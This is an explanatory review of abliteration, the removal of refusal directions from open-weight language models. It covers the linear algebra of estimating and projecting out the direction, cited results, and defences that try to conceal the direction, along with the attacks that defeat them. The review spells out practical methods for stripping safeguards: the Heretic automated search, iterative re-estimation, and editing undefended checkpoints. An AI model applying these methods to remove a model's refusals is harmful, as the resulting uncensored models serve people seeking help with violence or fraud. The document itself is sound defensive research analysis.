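# Whether safety-relevant internal directions can stay hidden from attackers who hold a model's weights

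## What is a refusal direction, and why can someone with the weights remove it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them, which is called open-weight release. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone can download a checkpoint (a saved set of weights), run it on their own hardware, alter it and share the altered copy.

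Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and similar harms. A company that hosts its own model can also use filters and account bans. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can omit these safeguards, leaving only the refusals that the weights themselves produce. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight, and calls the technical means of reducing that risk immature.

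Someone who holds the weights is a white-box attacker, who can read and change every weight and observe every intermediate value the model computes. Researchers have known since 2024 that such an attacker can disable most refusals in many chat models with very little compute. Refusal in these models depends heavily on a single direction in their internal activations. An attacker who estimates that direction can delete it, and the model then answers most harmful requests while otherwise working much as before. Practitioners call this abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

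### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (usually abbreviated MLP) transforms each token's own vector. Both parts add their output to the vector they received:

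x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If r̂ is a vector of length one in a concept's direction, the dot product h·r̂ measures how far the activation h extends along r̂. This number can be used to estimate how strongly the concept is present.

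### Estimating a direction and projecting it out

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is a difference in means. The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂. Removing the direction from an activation h is then a projection:

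h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

In a made-up two-dimensional example, two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 5) and (5, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Prompt | Activation h | Reading h·r̂ | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
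| Harmful 2 | (5, 7) | 8.6 | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |

Before the removal, the readings separate the two groups of prompts, with 7.0 and 8.6 in one group and 3.0 and 2.6 in the other. Afterwards, every reading along r̂ is zero. The two groups also have the same average, (0.32, −0.24), so no other direction at this layer separates them on average either. If later layers trigger a refusal whenever the reading exceeds 5, for example, the model no longer refuses anything.

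The attacker can build this subtraction into the weights instead of repeating it every time the model runs. Every component that writes to the residual stream does so through a weight matrix, and applying the same projection once to each of these matrices stops the components from writing along r̂. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that anyone can load and share.

### The evidence that one direction controls refusal

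Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, established the finding on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, which gave many candidate vectors per model. For each model, they kept the candidate that did most to stop refusal when removed and to cause refusal when added, while changing other behaviour little. This selection step is needed because averaging finds directions along which the two kinds of prompt differ, and only the test on behaviour shows which of them refusal depends on.

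They then ran two experiments on new prompts. In the first, they removed the direction at every layer and gave each model 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of these, but the altered models refused less often and produced unsafe text. In the second, they added the vector to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous. These results indicate that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

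Arditi and colleagues also tested the permanent edit to the weights on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The edit raised the attack success rate, the share of requests that the attacked model answers, from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen 72B. The edited Llama 2 7B answered only 22.6% of the requests with its default system prompt, a block of standing instructions that tells the model to avoid harmful content, but 79.9% without it. The edited model apparently still followed instructions, including an instruction to be careful, but an attacker who runs the model can leave that instruction out.

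The edit barely changed general ability. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on grade-school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where scores fell slightly across the models. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost under $5 in computing and, unlike fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), required no examples of harmful answers.

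Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction, and they warn that their findings may not apply to larger or proprietary models. Later work has reproduced the basic effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that removing each model's own direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models tested. Doubling does not imply a near-total loss of refusal, because a model that rarely complied with such requests could comply twice as often and still refuse most of them.

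### One direction or several

Later work has cast doubt on the 2024 title's claim that refusal depends on a "single" direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, a method that adjusts a vector in small steps to lower an error score. The score was lower when removing the vector made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and higher when removing it changed the answers to harmless prompts. Removing the vectors they found worked about as well as removing the difference in means, and reduced TruthfulQA performance about 40% less on average.

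Wollschläger and colleagues also found many refusal directions by looking for cones, which are sets of directions made by mixing a few perpendicular basis vectors in non-negative amounts, such that every mixture controls refusal. They sampled 256 vectors from each cone and tested them individually. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried had cones of up to five dimensions, but the weakest vectors in a cone controlled refusal less well as its dimension grew. This drop was steeper in small models, plausibly because they have fewer dimensions to hold these directions. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in the 14B version.

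Removing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. Projecting one out leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but the layers that follow are non-linear and can carry the change across. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer examined. Several directions met this condition to a good approximation and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. However, all the directions were trained towards the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the underlying mechanisms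 could be.

The refusal direction also varies with what the model is refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech and help with crime to questions that lack needed information or treat the model as a person. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs came close to 0. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, increasing refusals of all kinds of requests, including harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, with one producing moral objections and another producing short expressions of confusion.

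Removing the directions had less uniform effects. On a pooled test set, removing most of the single-category directions turned few refusals into answers (0% to 14.1% in Gemma 2). Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 81.1% into answers in Gemma 2, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different refusals share a substantial common component. However, some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They write that removing the safety direction made safety-style refusals collapse and cut the other kinds to roughly 30% to 50%, but on the pooled set removing the same direction changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma 2. The gap between the mixed and single-category directions is large enough to hold despite this discrepancy, though the precise strength of any one category's direction is less certain.

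Some evidence still suggests that refusal depends on very few dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped larger and larger portions of the part of a model's activations that carries moral content. In OLMo, the only model it tested causally, the effect on refusal levelled off after the first dimension, which tracked harm, while the effect on moral judgements kept growing.

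These results are more compatible than their titles suggest. A model can have many directions that each switch refusal off, and a simple average can be close to one of them. An attacker needs only one that works, so concealing one doesn't protect the model if the attacker can find another.

### A direction can separate prompts without causing refusal

The difference in means measures how harmful and harmless prompts differ, but the model's refusals may not depend on that difference, as the four invented prompts show.

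Two models can produce the same four activations at the layer in question, refuse the same two harmful prompts and answer the same two harmless ones, yet use different directions to do so. In model A, later layers trigger a refusal when the reading along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 5. In model B, later layers ignore r̂ and trigger a refusal when the reading along a perpendicular direction, ŝ = (0.8, −0.6), is between −0.5 and 1.5. The harmful prompts read 1.0 and −0.2 along ŝ, inside that range, and the harmless ones read −1.0 and 1.8, outside it.

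An attacker who averages activations obtains r = (3, 4) from either model. Removing r̂ disables refusal in model A but has no effect in model B, because the projection doesn't change any reading along ŝ. Adding r also changes only model A's behavior. It moves the first harmless prompt from (1, 3) to (4, 7), where the reading along r̂ is 8.0 and model A refuses, but the reading along ŝ stays at −1.0, so model B answers. The averages don't reveal ŝ either, since both groups average 0.4 along it.

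So r̂ is a separating direction in both models but a causal direction only in model A. An attacker cannot tell from good separation which model they have, so they have to intervene and watch the behaviour. Model B's rule is contrived, but the same can happen in a real network, for instance when refusal depends on something the model computes at a different layer or token from the one whose activations the attacker averaged. Defences published in 2026 try to make models like A more like B.

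Trained models already show part of this gap. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it. The informative cases were harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the user's text, activations grouped by content, so an accepted harmful request lay nearer to other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they grouped by behaviour, so the same request lay nearer to accepted ones. The difference in mean activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was about 0.1.

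To test whether the two directions encode different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question on whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request therefore called for an affirmative reply instead of a refusal. Moving the model's internal representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". These results would be expected if the first direction encodes harm and the second merely encodes refusal.

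The harmfulness and refusal directions are only partly separate. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, compared with 100% when they added the refusal direction. In Qwen 2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect. Harmfulness seems to be an earlier step that contributes to refusal, more strongly in some models than in others. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports the same general structure in five model families.

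The clearest real counterpart to model B is the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026). The direction that detects harm separated harmful from harmless prompts moderately well. Its Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, peaked at 0.95 at the ninth layer. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to that direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 had an effect that died out before the output, so pushing along that direction alone does not make the model refuse.

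### How studies measure an attack

Attack success rate is the most common measure in this literature, but its definition varies. The HarmBench figures above come from a classifier model that examines each response. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), a paper on one of the defences, defines the rate as one minus the refusal rate, so any response other than a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, and a damaged model that emits nonsense scores as fully compromised.

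Detecting refusals is error-prone. Many studies search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can miss what follows the apology. Adam Hadley reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that when 27 models were tested on requests related to terrorism, 15% of responses opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. A harm score avoids some of these problems. A classifier rates how far each response complied with the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, so a partial or incoherent answer can receive a low score.

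Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Studies report it as the share of harmless prompts refused. It matters for judging a defence because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

The last measure asks how much an edit changed the model's behaviour overall. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such sets of probabilities, P from one version of the model and Q from another:

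KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is zero only if both versions give every token the same probability. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the edited one gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Researchers compute it on harmless prompts, where an attacker wants as little change as possible. *Bait-and-Recover* counts only edits that keep the divergence under 0.10, on the grounds that an attacker has little use for an edit that removes refusals but breaks the model.

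### How common edited models are

People make and share such models in large numbers. Much of the recent growth in abliteration comes from automated edit search, software that tries many weight edits and keeps the one that removes the most refusal with the least damage. The defence studies use a tool of this kind called Heretic. *Bait-and-Recover* reports that, as of May 23, 2026, Heretic's project page listed over 3,000 models that the community had made with it.

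Wider counts include models whose makers removed refusal by other means, chiefly fine-tuning. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) found 12,360 repositories tied to the removal of safeguards on Hugging Face, the main public host for open models. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware, and the rest held merged models and training datasets. A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the same site. The two studies searched and classified differently, so the small gap between their totals is weak evidence about growth. The earlier study also found that the number of newly created uncensored models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025.

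The edits generally work. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative modified models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Modified models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as ones five times their size. In a test described in CTC Sentinel, the two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Hadley adds that the outcome of abliteration is uncertain at the largest scale and that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. The small and mid-sized models in the 2024 experiments mostly avoided this drop in performance.

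## What does it mean to hide the direction, and from which attacker?

Abliteration works when the direction an attacker estimates from a released model is close to one that refusal depends on. Concealment means changing the model before release so that the two directions differ, while the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Of the two invented models above, only model B conceals its refusal direction, because its refusals don't depend on r̂.

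*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) measures this gap by the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the directions an attacker removes and those that refusal depends on. When there is only one of each, the overlap is the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so it is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. A low overlap does not prove that a model is safe, because removing one direction can disturb a perpendicular one in later layers.

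Linear concept erasure, an older family of methods, removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. A defender cannot use it to hide the refusal direction because, as *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out, erasing refusal this way would also stop the model from refusing, which is what the attacker wants.

The defences published in 2026 create the gap in three ways. *Bait-and-Recover* and AMRA (Truong, 2026, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*) alter the signal where the attacker reads it and restore it later in the network. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) plants a strong decoy signal for the attacker to find and remove. INSEP makes harmful and harmless prompts lie close together along the estimated direction.

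### Concealment and hardening

Hardening does not hide the direction. Methods such as ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) remove an estimated direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Brugere and colleagues object that harmful and harmless prompts stay far apart in such a model's internal representations. An attacker can therefore use other prompts, another layer or another token to estimate a direction that the training did not cover.

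Some evidence supports this objection. Muhamed and colleagues tested a published ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. It answered 4.4% of harmful requests after the standard removal of one direction per layer, but 85.3% after a Heretic search, almost as many as the undefended model (88.7%). However, a model defended with RepBend, which also relies on fine-tuning, answered only 1.3% after a Heretic search, so training-based defences do not always fail this test. Results for the same method also vary between studies. Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models with ReFAT and let the attacker choose the layer. Even the simplest attack then produced an average harm score of 0.64, compared with 0.46 without a defence.

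Concealment has the opposite weakness. Truong notes that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to locate without strengthening it, so an attacker who finds it another way can still remove it. He suggests combining concealment with hardening. The two already overlap in DDO, whose optimisation repeatedly simulates the attack on the current weights, much as hardening does, but adjusts only the decoys.

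### Where an estimate can come from

Most attacks estimate the direction from the model's activations on a set of prompts, and concealment mostly targets this kind of estimate. The attacker picks the prompts, the layer and the token position, and each choice can change the estimate. Brugere and colleagues, for example, used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in their attacks and read the activations at the last token of each.

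An attacker can also find a direction by optimising against the model's behaviour, as in the gradient searches of Wollschläger and colleagues. Such a search can work even when averages are misleading. In model B, a difference in means misses ŝ, but moving every activation by 3 along ŝ takes the harmful prompts' readings from 1.0 and −0.2 to 4.0 and 2.8, outside the range that triggers refusal. The model then answers, which shows the attacker that ŝ matters.

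The third possible source is the difference between two checkpoints. An attacker who holds the model from both before and after the defence can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly what the defender changed. They rarely need to, though, because they can abliterate the undefended model instead. The comparison would be useful mainly if the defended checkpoint had something the older one lacked, such as further training.

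### A ladder of attackers

Whether a direction counts as hidden depends on how the attacker looks for it. The weakest attacker has one fixed estimate of the direction, perhaps computed on an earlier version of the model, and applies it without examining the defended one. A defender can easily defeat this attacker, for example by rotating all of model A's activations by 90 degrees and adjusting the later layers to match. The harmful average moves from (5, 6) to (−6, 5) and the harmless average from (2, 2) to (−2, 2). The model behaves exactly as before, but its refusals now depend on (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂, so removing r̂ no longer affects them.

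An attacker can undo this protection by re-estimating the direction on the defended model. The new difference in means is (−4, 3), which points along the direction that refusal now depends on. Muhamed and colleagues tried a similar 60-degree rotation on Llama 3 8B. After re-estimation, the model answered 68% of harmful requests.

More persistent attackers also try different layers and strengths. They can compute a difference in means at each layer, then remove all or part of it from some or all layers. Heretic automates this search. The defence studies ran Heretic for 200 trials and reported the most damaging result, in some cases considering only edits that had little effect on ordinary behaviour.

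Such a search still relies on averages, but other estimators use more of the information in the activations. Optimal-transport methods match both the average and the spread of the harmful activations to those of the harmless ones. Another attack fits a self-organising map, a set of reference points distributed over the harmful activations, and removes several local directions instead of one. Directions found by optimising against behaviour also belong at this level.

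An attacker can also work in rounds. After removing one direction, they rerun the prompts without it, estimate the remaining difference and remove that too. Muhamed and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds. Repetition is a particular concern for defenses that use decoys, since removing a decoy may expose the signal it was covering.

The last two attackers don't need to find a direction. One fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. The other has the undefended checkpoint and edits that instead of the defended model.

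These levels are only roughly in order of difficulty. Obtaining an undefended checkpoint takes no skill if it is already public, and a defence can resist one attack but fail against another of similar sophistication. Brugere and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a general safety method that perturbs a model's activations during training. Its average harm score was 0.04 under affine concept editing, which replaces the activations' component along the estimated direction with a fixed offset, but 0.51 under Heretic. They also found that the original evaluation of each earlier abliteration defence had used at most one attack from this family. One such test gives little indication of what another attacker could do.

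### What the four papers assume

All four papers test at least an attacker who makes a new estimate of the direction on the defended model, but they differ in what else they allow the attacker to do. In the table, "not stated" means the paper's description of the attacker doesn't cover that point.

| Attacker's knowledge or method | AMRA | Bait-and-Recover | DDO | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the defence | Not stated | Not stated | Granted | Not stated |
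| Computing power | Not stated | Enough for a default Heretic search | Limited | Unlimited |
| Fresh estimate on the defended model | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Search over layers and strengths | Untested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Other estimators or several directions | Untested | Untested | Several directions tested; other estimators left to future work | Both tested, but not directions optimised on the defended model |
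| Repeated rounds | Untested | Untested | Tested, up to eight | Not among its five attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Not stated | No protection claimed | Excluded | Excluded, apart from a side test |
| Holds the undefended checkpoint | Excluded | Not stated | Excluded | Not stated |

AMRA has the narrowest test, since Truong ran only one attack and acknowledges that iterative searches or nonlinear probes might defeat the defence. Brugere and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited offline computing, because a single success is enough to produce an edited model that can circulate. They let the attacker choose the layer, the strength and the number of directions, and they judge each defence against the strongest setting that leaves the model coherent. *INSEP* therefore covers the widest range of estimators, while *Decoy Direction Optimization* goes further in testing repeated rounds of attack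 and is the only one to state that the attacker knows the defence.

These methods assume that the attacker doesn't have the undefended checkpoint, which limits where they can be useful. Truong intends AMRA for developers who have not yet released a model, and says that access to the original defeats its purpose. The experiments simulate a first release using families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but the defense would not protect those models because anyone can already download the undefended versions.

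Muhamed and colleagues also suggest that hosting platforms and other distributors could apply DDO to community-made models before passing them on. Their threat model covers this case only if nobody else has published the same model without the defence, because hardening a distributor's copy does not change copies elsewhere.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about DDO, following Kerckhoffs's principle that an encryption system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The encryption method can be public because its user keeps the key apart from the messages and can replace it after a leak.

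The principle suits open-weight defences, since their designers publish the methods. But a released checkpoint has no secret key that is withheld from the attacker. AMRA replaces refusal signals with random vectors, and DDO starts its optimisation from random decoy directions. An attacker could not guess these random numbers but doesn't need to, because their effects are in the weights. The weights also contain whatever the model needs in order to refuse. If an early layer disguises the refusal signal, later layers must still be able to use it, and the attacker has those layers too. AMRA rewrites matrices in later layers so that they can use the disguised signal.

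The undefended checkpoint is the closest thing these defences have to a secret key, because the developer can withhold it. But the developer cannot replace it after a leak, and withholding it doesn't stop attackers from examining the defended weights. Those weights still contain the refusal mechanism, so the protection comes from the work needed to find it.

Knowing the method can reduce that work. DDO's edited neurons respond to the original refusal direction, so an attacker who knew that direction could look for neurons aligned with it and switch them off. Muhamed and colleagues tested versions of this attack that used the direction estimated from the defended model. The decoys distort that estimate, so the edited neurons did not stand out and the attacks only partly restored compliance. An attacker with a better estimate might restore more.

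### The case for raising the cost

The defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as a way to make attacks harder, "not a complete safety guarantee", and accept that determined attackers with enough resources can bypass it. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes estimation harder but does not prove that an attack is impossible.

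Their argument depends on how most people remove refusals. Heretic runs in minutes on a single graphics processor and requires no machine-learning expertise. *Bait-and-Recover* reports that fine-tuning takes substantially more computing and often damages general ability if the attacker doesn't control it carefully. A defence that blocks the easier method could deter casual users even if experts still get through. It can also be quick to apply. One DDO optimisation run takes about two minutes on a data-centre processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences in the same study.

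Muhamed and colleagues express the attacker's choice as a formula:

value of attack = A − λ · max(τ − U, 0) − c

Here A is the share of harmful requests the edited model answers, U is the quality of its output, τ is the lowest quality the attacker will accept, λ is the penalty for each point below τ, and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose λ is 0.1 and τ is 6. Against an undefended model, a simple edit might give A = 0.85, U = 7 and c = 0.02, for a value of 0.83. If a defence cuts A to 0.05, the value of the same edit falls to 0.03. A longer attack on the defended model might give A = 0.60, U = 5 and c = 0.10, for a value of 0.40. The defence roughly halves what the attacker can gain, but attacking is still worthwhile.

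Under one definition, a defence is a deterrent if no attack in a chosen set can raise compliance to a given level while keeping quality acceptable. Whether a defence qualifies depends on the set, so one that deters direction-removal attacks may not deter fine-tuning.

The argument that hiding the direction makes attacks take more effort is weakest where edited models are easy to share. One capable attacker can do the extra work and upload the result, and everyone else only has to download it. Tools also spread expertise. Heretic combines techniques from earlier abliteration projects, and its developers or others could automate a successful bypass in the same way. Hiding the direction would then keep adding to attackers' work only if the bypass still took substantial resources to run. Even then, an attacker would have little reason to put more resources into finding a hidden direction than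 fine-tuning the model would take, which limits how much protection concealment can add.

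## Can the signal be altered where the attacker reads it and restored later?

An attacker who estimates a refusal direction by averaging has to read the residual stream at particular layers and tokens. The model's later layers read the same stream through weight matrices that the defender can rewrite before release. A defender can therefore try to change the signal in the stream so that averaging gives the attacker an unhelpful direction, and then adjust the layers that follow so that the model refuses as before. AMRA and Bait-and-Recover both do this, but AMRA calculates the changes from a formula while Bait-and-Recover trains them.

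### How AMRA moves the signal

Truong, who published AMRA in June 2026, starts where an attacker would, with an estimate of the refusal direction. The next step is to find the components that write refusal into the residual stream. AMRA leaves most of what these writers produce alone. It redirects only the part that lies along the refusal direction, sending it along a random vector, the alias:

W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

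Here W is the weight matrix of one writer. The rows of R are k refusal directions, and the rows of A are k aliases, one for each direction. The product RW picks out what the writer puts along the refusal directions. Multiplying that by −Rᵀ takes it out of the output, and multiplying it by Aᵀ puts the same amounts back along the aliases. With one refusal direction r of length one and one alias a, an output y becomes

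y′ = y + (r·y)(a − r)

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, r is (1, 0, 0) and a is (0, 0, 1). A writer produces (7, 2, 0) for a harmful prompt and (1, 2, 0) for a harmless one. After the edit, it produces (0, 2, 7) and (0, 2, 1). An attacker who still removes the first coordinate changes nothing, because that coordinate is already zero.

The model would now also stop refusing, because its later layers read refusal from the first coordinate. AMRA's last step therefore corrects the readers, the matrices that later components use to take input from the stream. In the example, a reader that responded to the first coordinate has to respond to the third instead, so that it still receives 7 for the harmful prompt and 1 for the harmless one.

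The correction is exact here only because nothing else used the third coordinate. If the writer's original output had been (7, 2, 3), the edited output would be (0, 2, 10), and no reader could separate the refusal part of the 10 from the part that was already there. Real models have more dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional stream like Llama 3 8B's, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016, so a random alias rarely overlaps much with any one thing the model already represents. It can still overlap slightly with many of them, and each further alias adds to the interference.

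### Why a single alias gives little protection

If every writer used the same alias, an attacker could defeat AMRA by re-estimating the direction, just as with a rotation. In the example, the two outputs differ by (6, 0, 0) before the edit and by (0, 0, 6) after it, so recomputing the difference in means gives the alias direction.

AMRA would do better if the signal pointed in different directions in different parts of the network, for example if the writers in early layers used one alias and those in late layers used another. An attacker who estimated the direction once, at an early layer, and removed it everywhere would miss the later alias, but one who estimated it separately at each layer could find both. Muhamed and colleagues tried three linear disguises other than AMRA, and attack success rates were still 68% to 92% once the attacker re-estimated the direction.

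### AMRA's results after the attack

Truong tested AMRA on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, measuring how strongly each model still refused after abliteration. Higher refusal scores mean more refusal. The score is not a percentage and can fall below zero.

| Model | Refusal score after attack, undefended | Refusal score after attack, with AMRA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.69 | 7.85 | +2.16 |
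| Gemma-2-9B | −16.01 | −1.31 | +14.70 |

The Llama result is hard to interpret because the undefended model's score was still well above zero after the attack. If zero means that refusing and complying are equally likely, as it would on a log-odds scale, the attack had not turned this model towards compliance, and AMRA had little damage to prevent. That would be unusual for this model, since Muhamed and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B answered 85.1% of harmful requests after the standard removal of its refusal direction. Either Truong's attack was weaker than the standard removal, or the score misses much of what an attack does to the responses.

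The attack clearly worked on Gemma, and AMRA undid most of the drop in the score. But the score stayed negative, which Truong lists as a limitation. If the score is again read as log-odds, the defended model would still lean towards answering harmful requests.

The protection also damaged Gemma's performance much more than Llama's. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 0.562 to 0.336, so it solved about 40% fewer problems than before. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama lost less than half a percentage point on MMLU. Truong used higher-rank updates on Gemma, so interference between the aliases and the model's other representations may explain part of the damage. He suggests that searching more thoroughly for settings, or tailoring the method to each architecture, might reduce it.

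Truong's HarmBench results don't show whether AMRA keeps Gemma safe under attack, because they appear to come from models that had not been attacked. Truong reports that Gemma's rate of harmful outputs with AMRA is similar to the baseline, but the undefended model scores only 0.02, as one would expect without an attack. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, the undefended Llama 3 8B answered 3.8% of harmful requests sent to it directly and Gemma 2 9B answered 1.3%, and these rates rose to 85.1% and 66.5% after direction removal. If Truong had measured harmful outputs after the attack, the undefended models should have scored far above 0.02, and a gain of 14.70 points in refusal should have made a visible difference between the defended and undefended Gemma.

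Truong therefore almost certainly took the HarmBench measurements without applying the attack. They indicate that the edit itself doesn't make a model more willing to produce harmful content, but they aren't evidence that the model resists abliteration. The only evidence of that in Truong's results is the refusal score.

The test was also small for a method that depends on random vectors. Brugere and colleagues record no variation of random seeds in Truong's experiments in their survey of earlier evaluations, so it is unclear how much the results depend on which aliases were drawn. When they retested AMRA, low harm scores under attack often meant only that the model's answers had degraded.

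### Bait and recovery in neighbouring layers

In *Bait-and-Recover* (September 2026), Gao, Xie and colleagues train the disguise instead of calculating it. They add a pair of adapters to neighbouring layers. Each adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix, and its low rank lets it change the matrix's output along only a few directions. In Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in the study, the rank was four at every layer.

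The first adapter, the bait, distorts the stream at a layer where an attacker might read it. The second, the recovery adapter, sits at the next layer and is trained to restore the stream to what it would have been without the bait. After training, the defender merges both into the model's ordinary weights, so the released checkpoint runs with standard software and has no separate part that an attacker could switch off.

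Gao and colleagues measure how useful a layer is to an attacker by its Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread inside them. For readings along a direction, it is

F = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)² / (σ²_harmful + σ²_harmless)

where μ is a group's average reading and σ² its variance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful prompts read 7.0 and 8.6 along the refusal direction, and the harmless ones read 3.0 and 2.6. The averages are 7.8 and 2.8, the variances are 0.64 and 0.04, and F is 25/0.68, or about 37. A defender could lower it by bringing the averages together, or by leaving them where they are and scattering the readings. If both variances rose to 4, F would fall to about 3. The groups in real models overlap far more than in this example. In the undefended Qwen3-4B, the ratio was between 0.65 and 1.54 at the layers that Gao and colleagues later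 edited.

Three loss terms, which are penalties that training tries to reduce, shape each pair of adapters:

- L_Fisher rises with the Fisher ratio at the bait's layer, so reducing it makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart there.
- L_vis concerns the visibility of the bait. It has a threshold, τ_vis = 0.20, and its apparent purpose is to stop the bait from shrinking until it no longer affects what an attacker measures.
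- L_rec rises with the distance between the stream at the next layer and the same stream in a reference model without this pair of adapters.

The two adapters learn from different terms:

bait: λ_vis L_vis + λ_Fisher L_Fisher

recovery adapter: λ_rec L_rec

Gao and colleagues keep the terms apart with what they call gradient routing, so the recovery term adjusts only the adapter that makes the correction. If it could adjust both adapters, it would weaken the bait as well as strengthen the correction, because the easiest way to restore the stream is not to distort it. The weights λ_vis, λ_Fisher and λ_rec are 4, 2 and 0.5.

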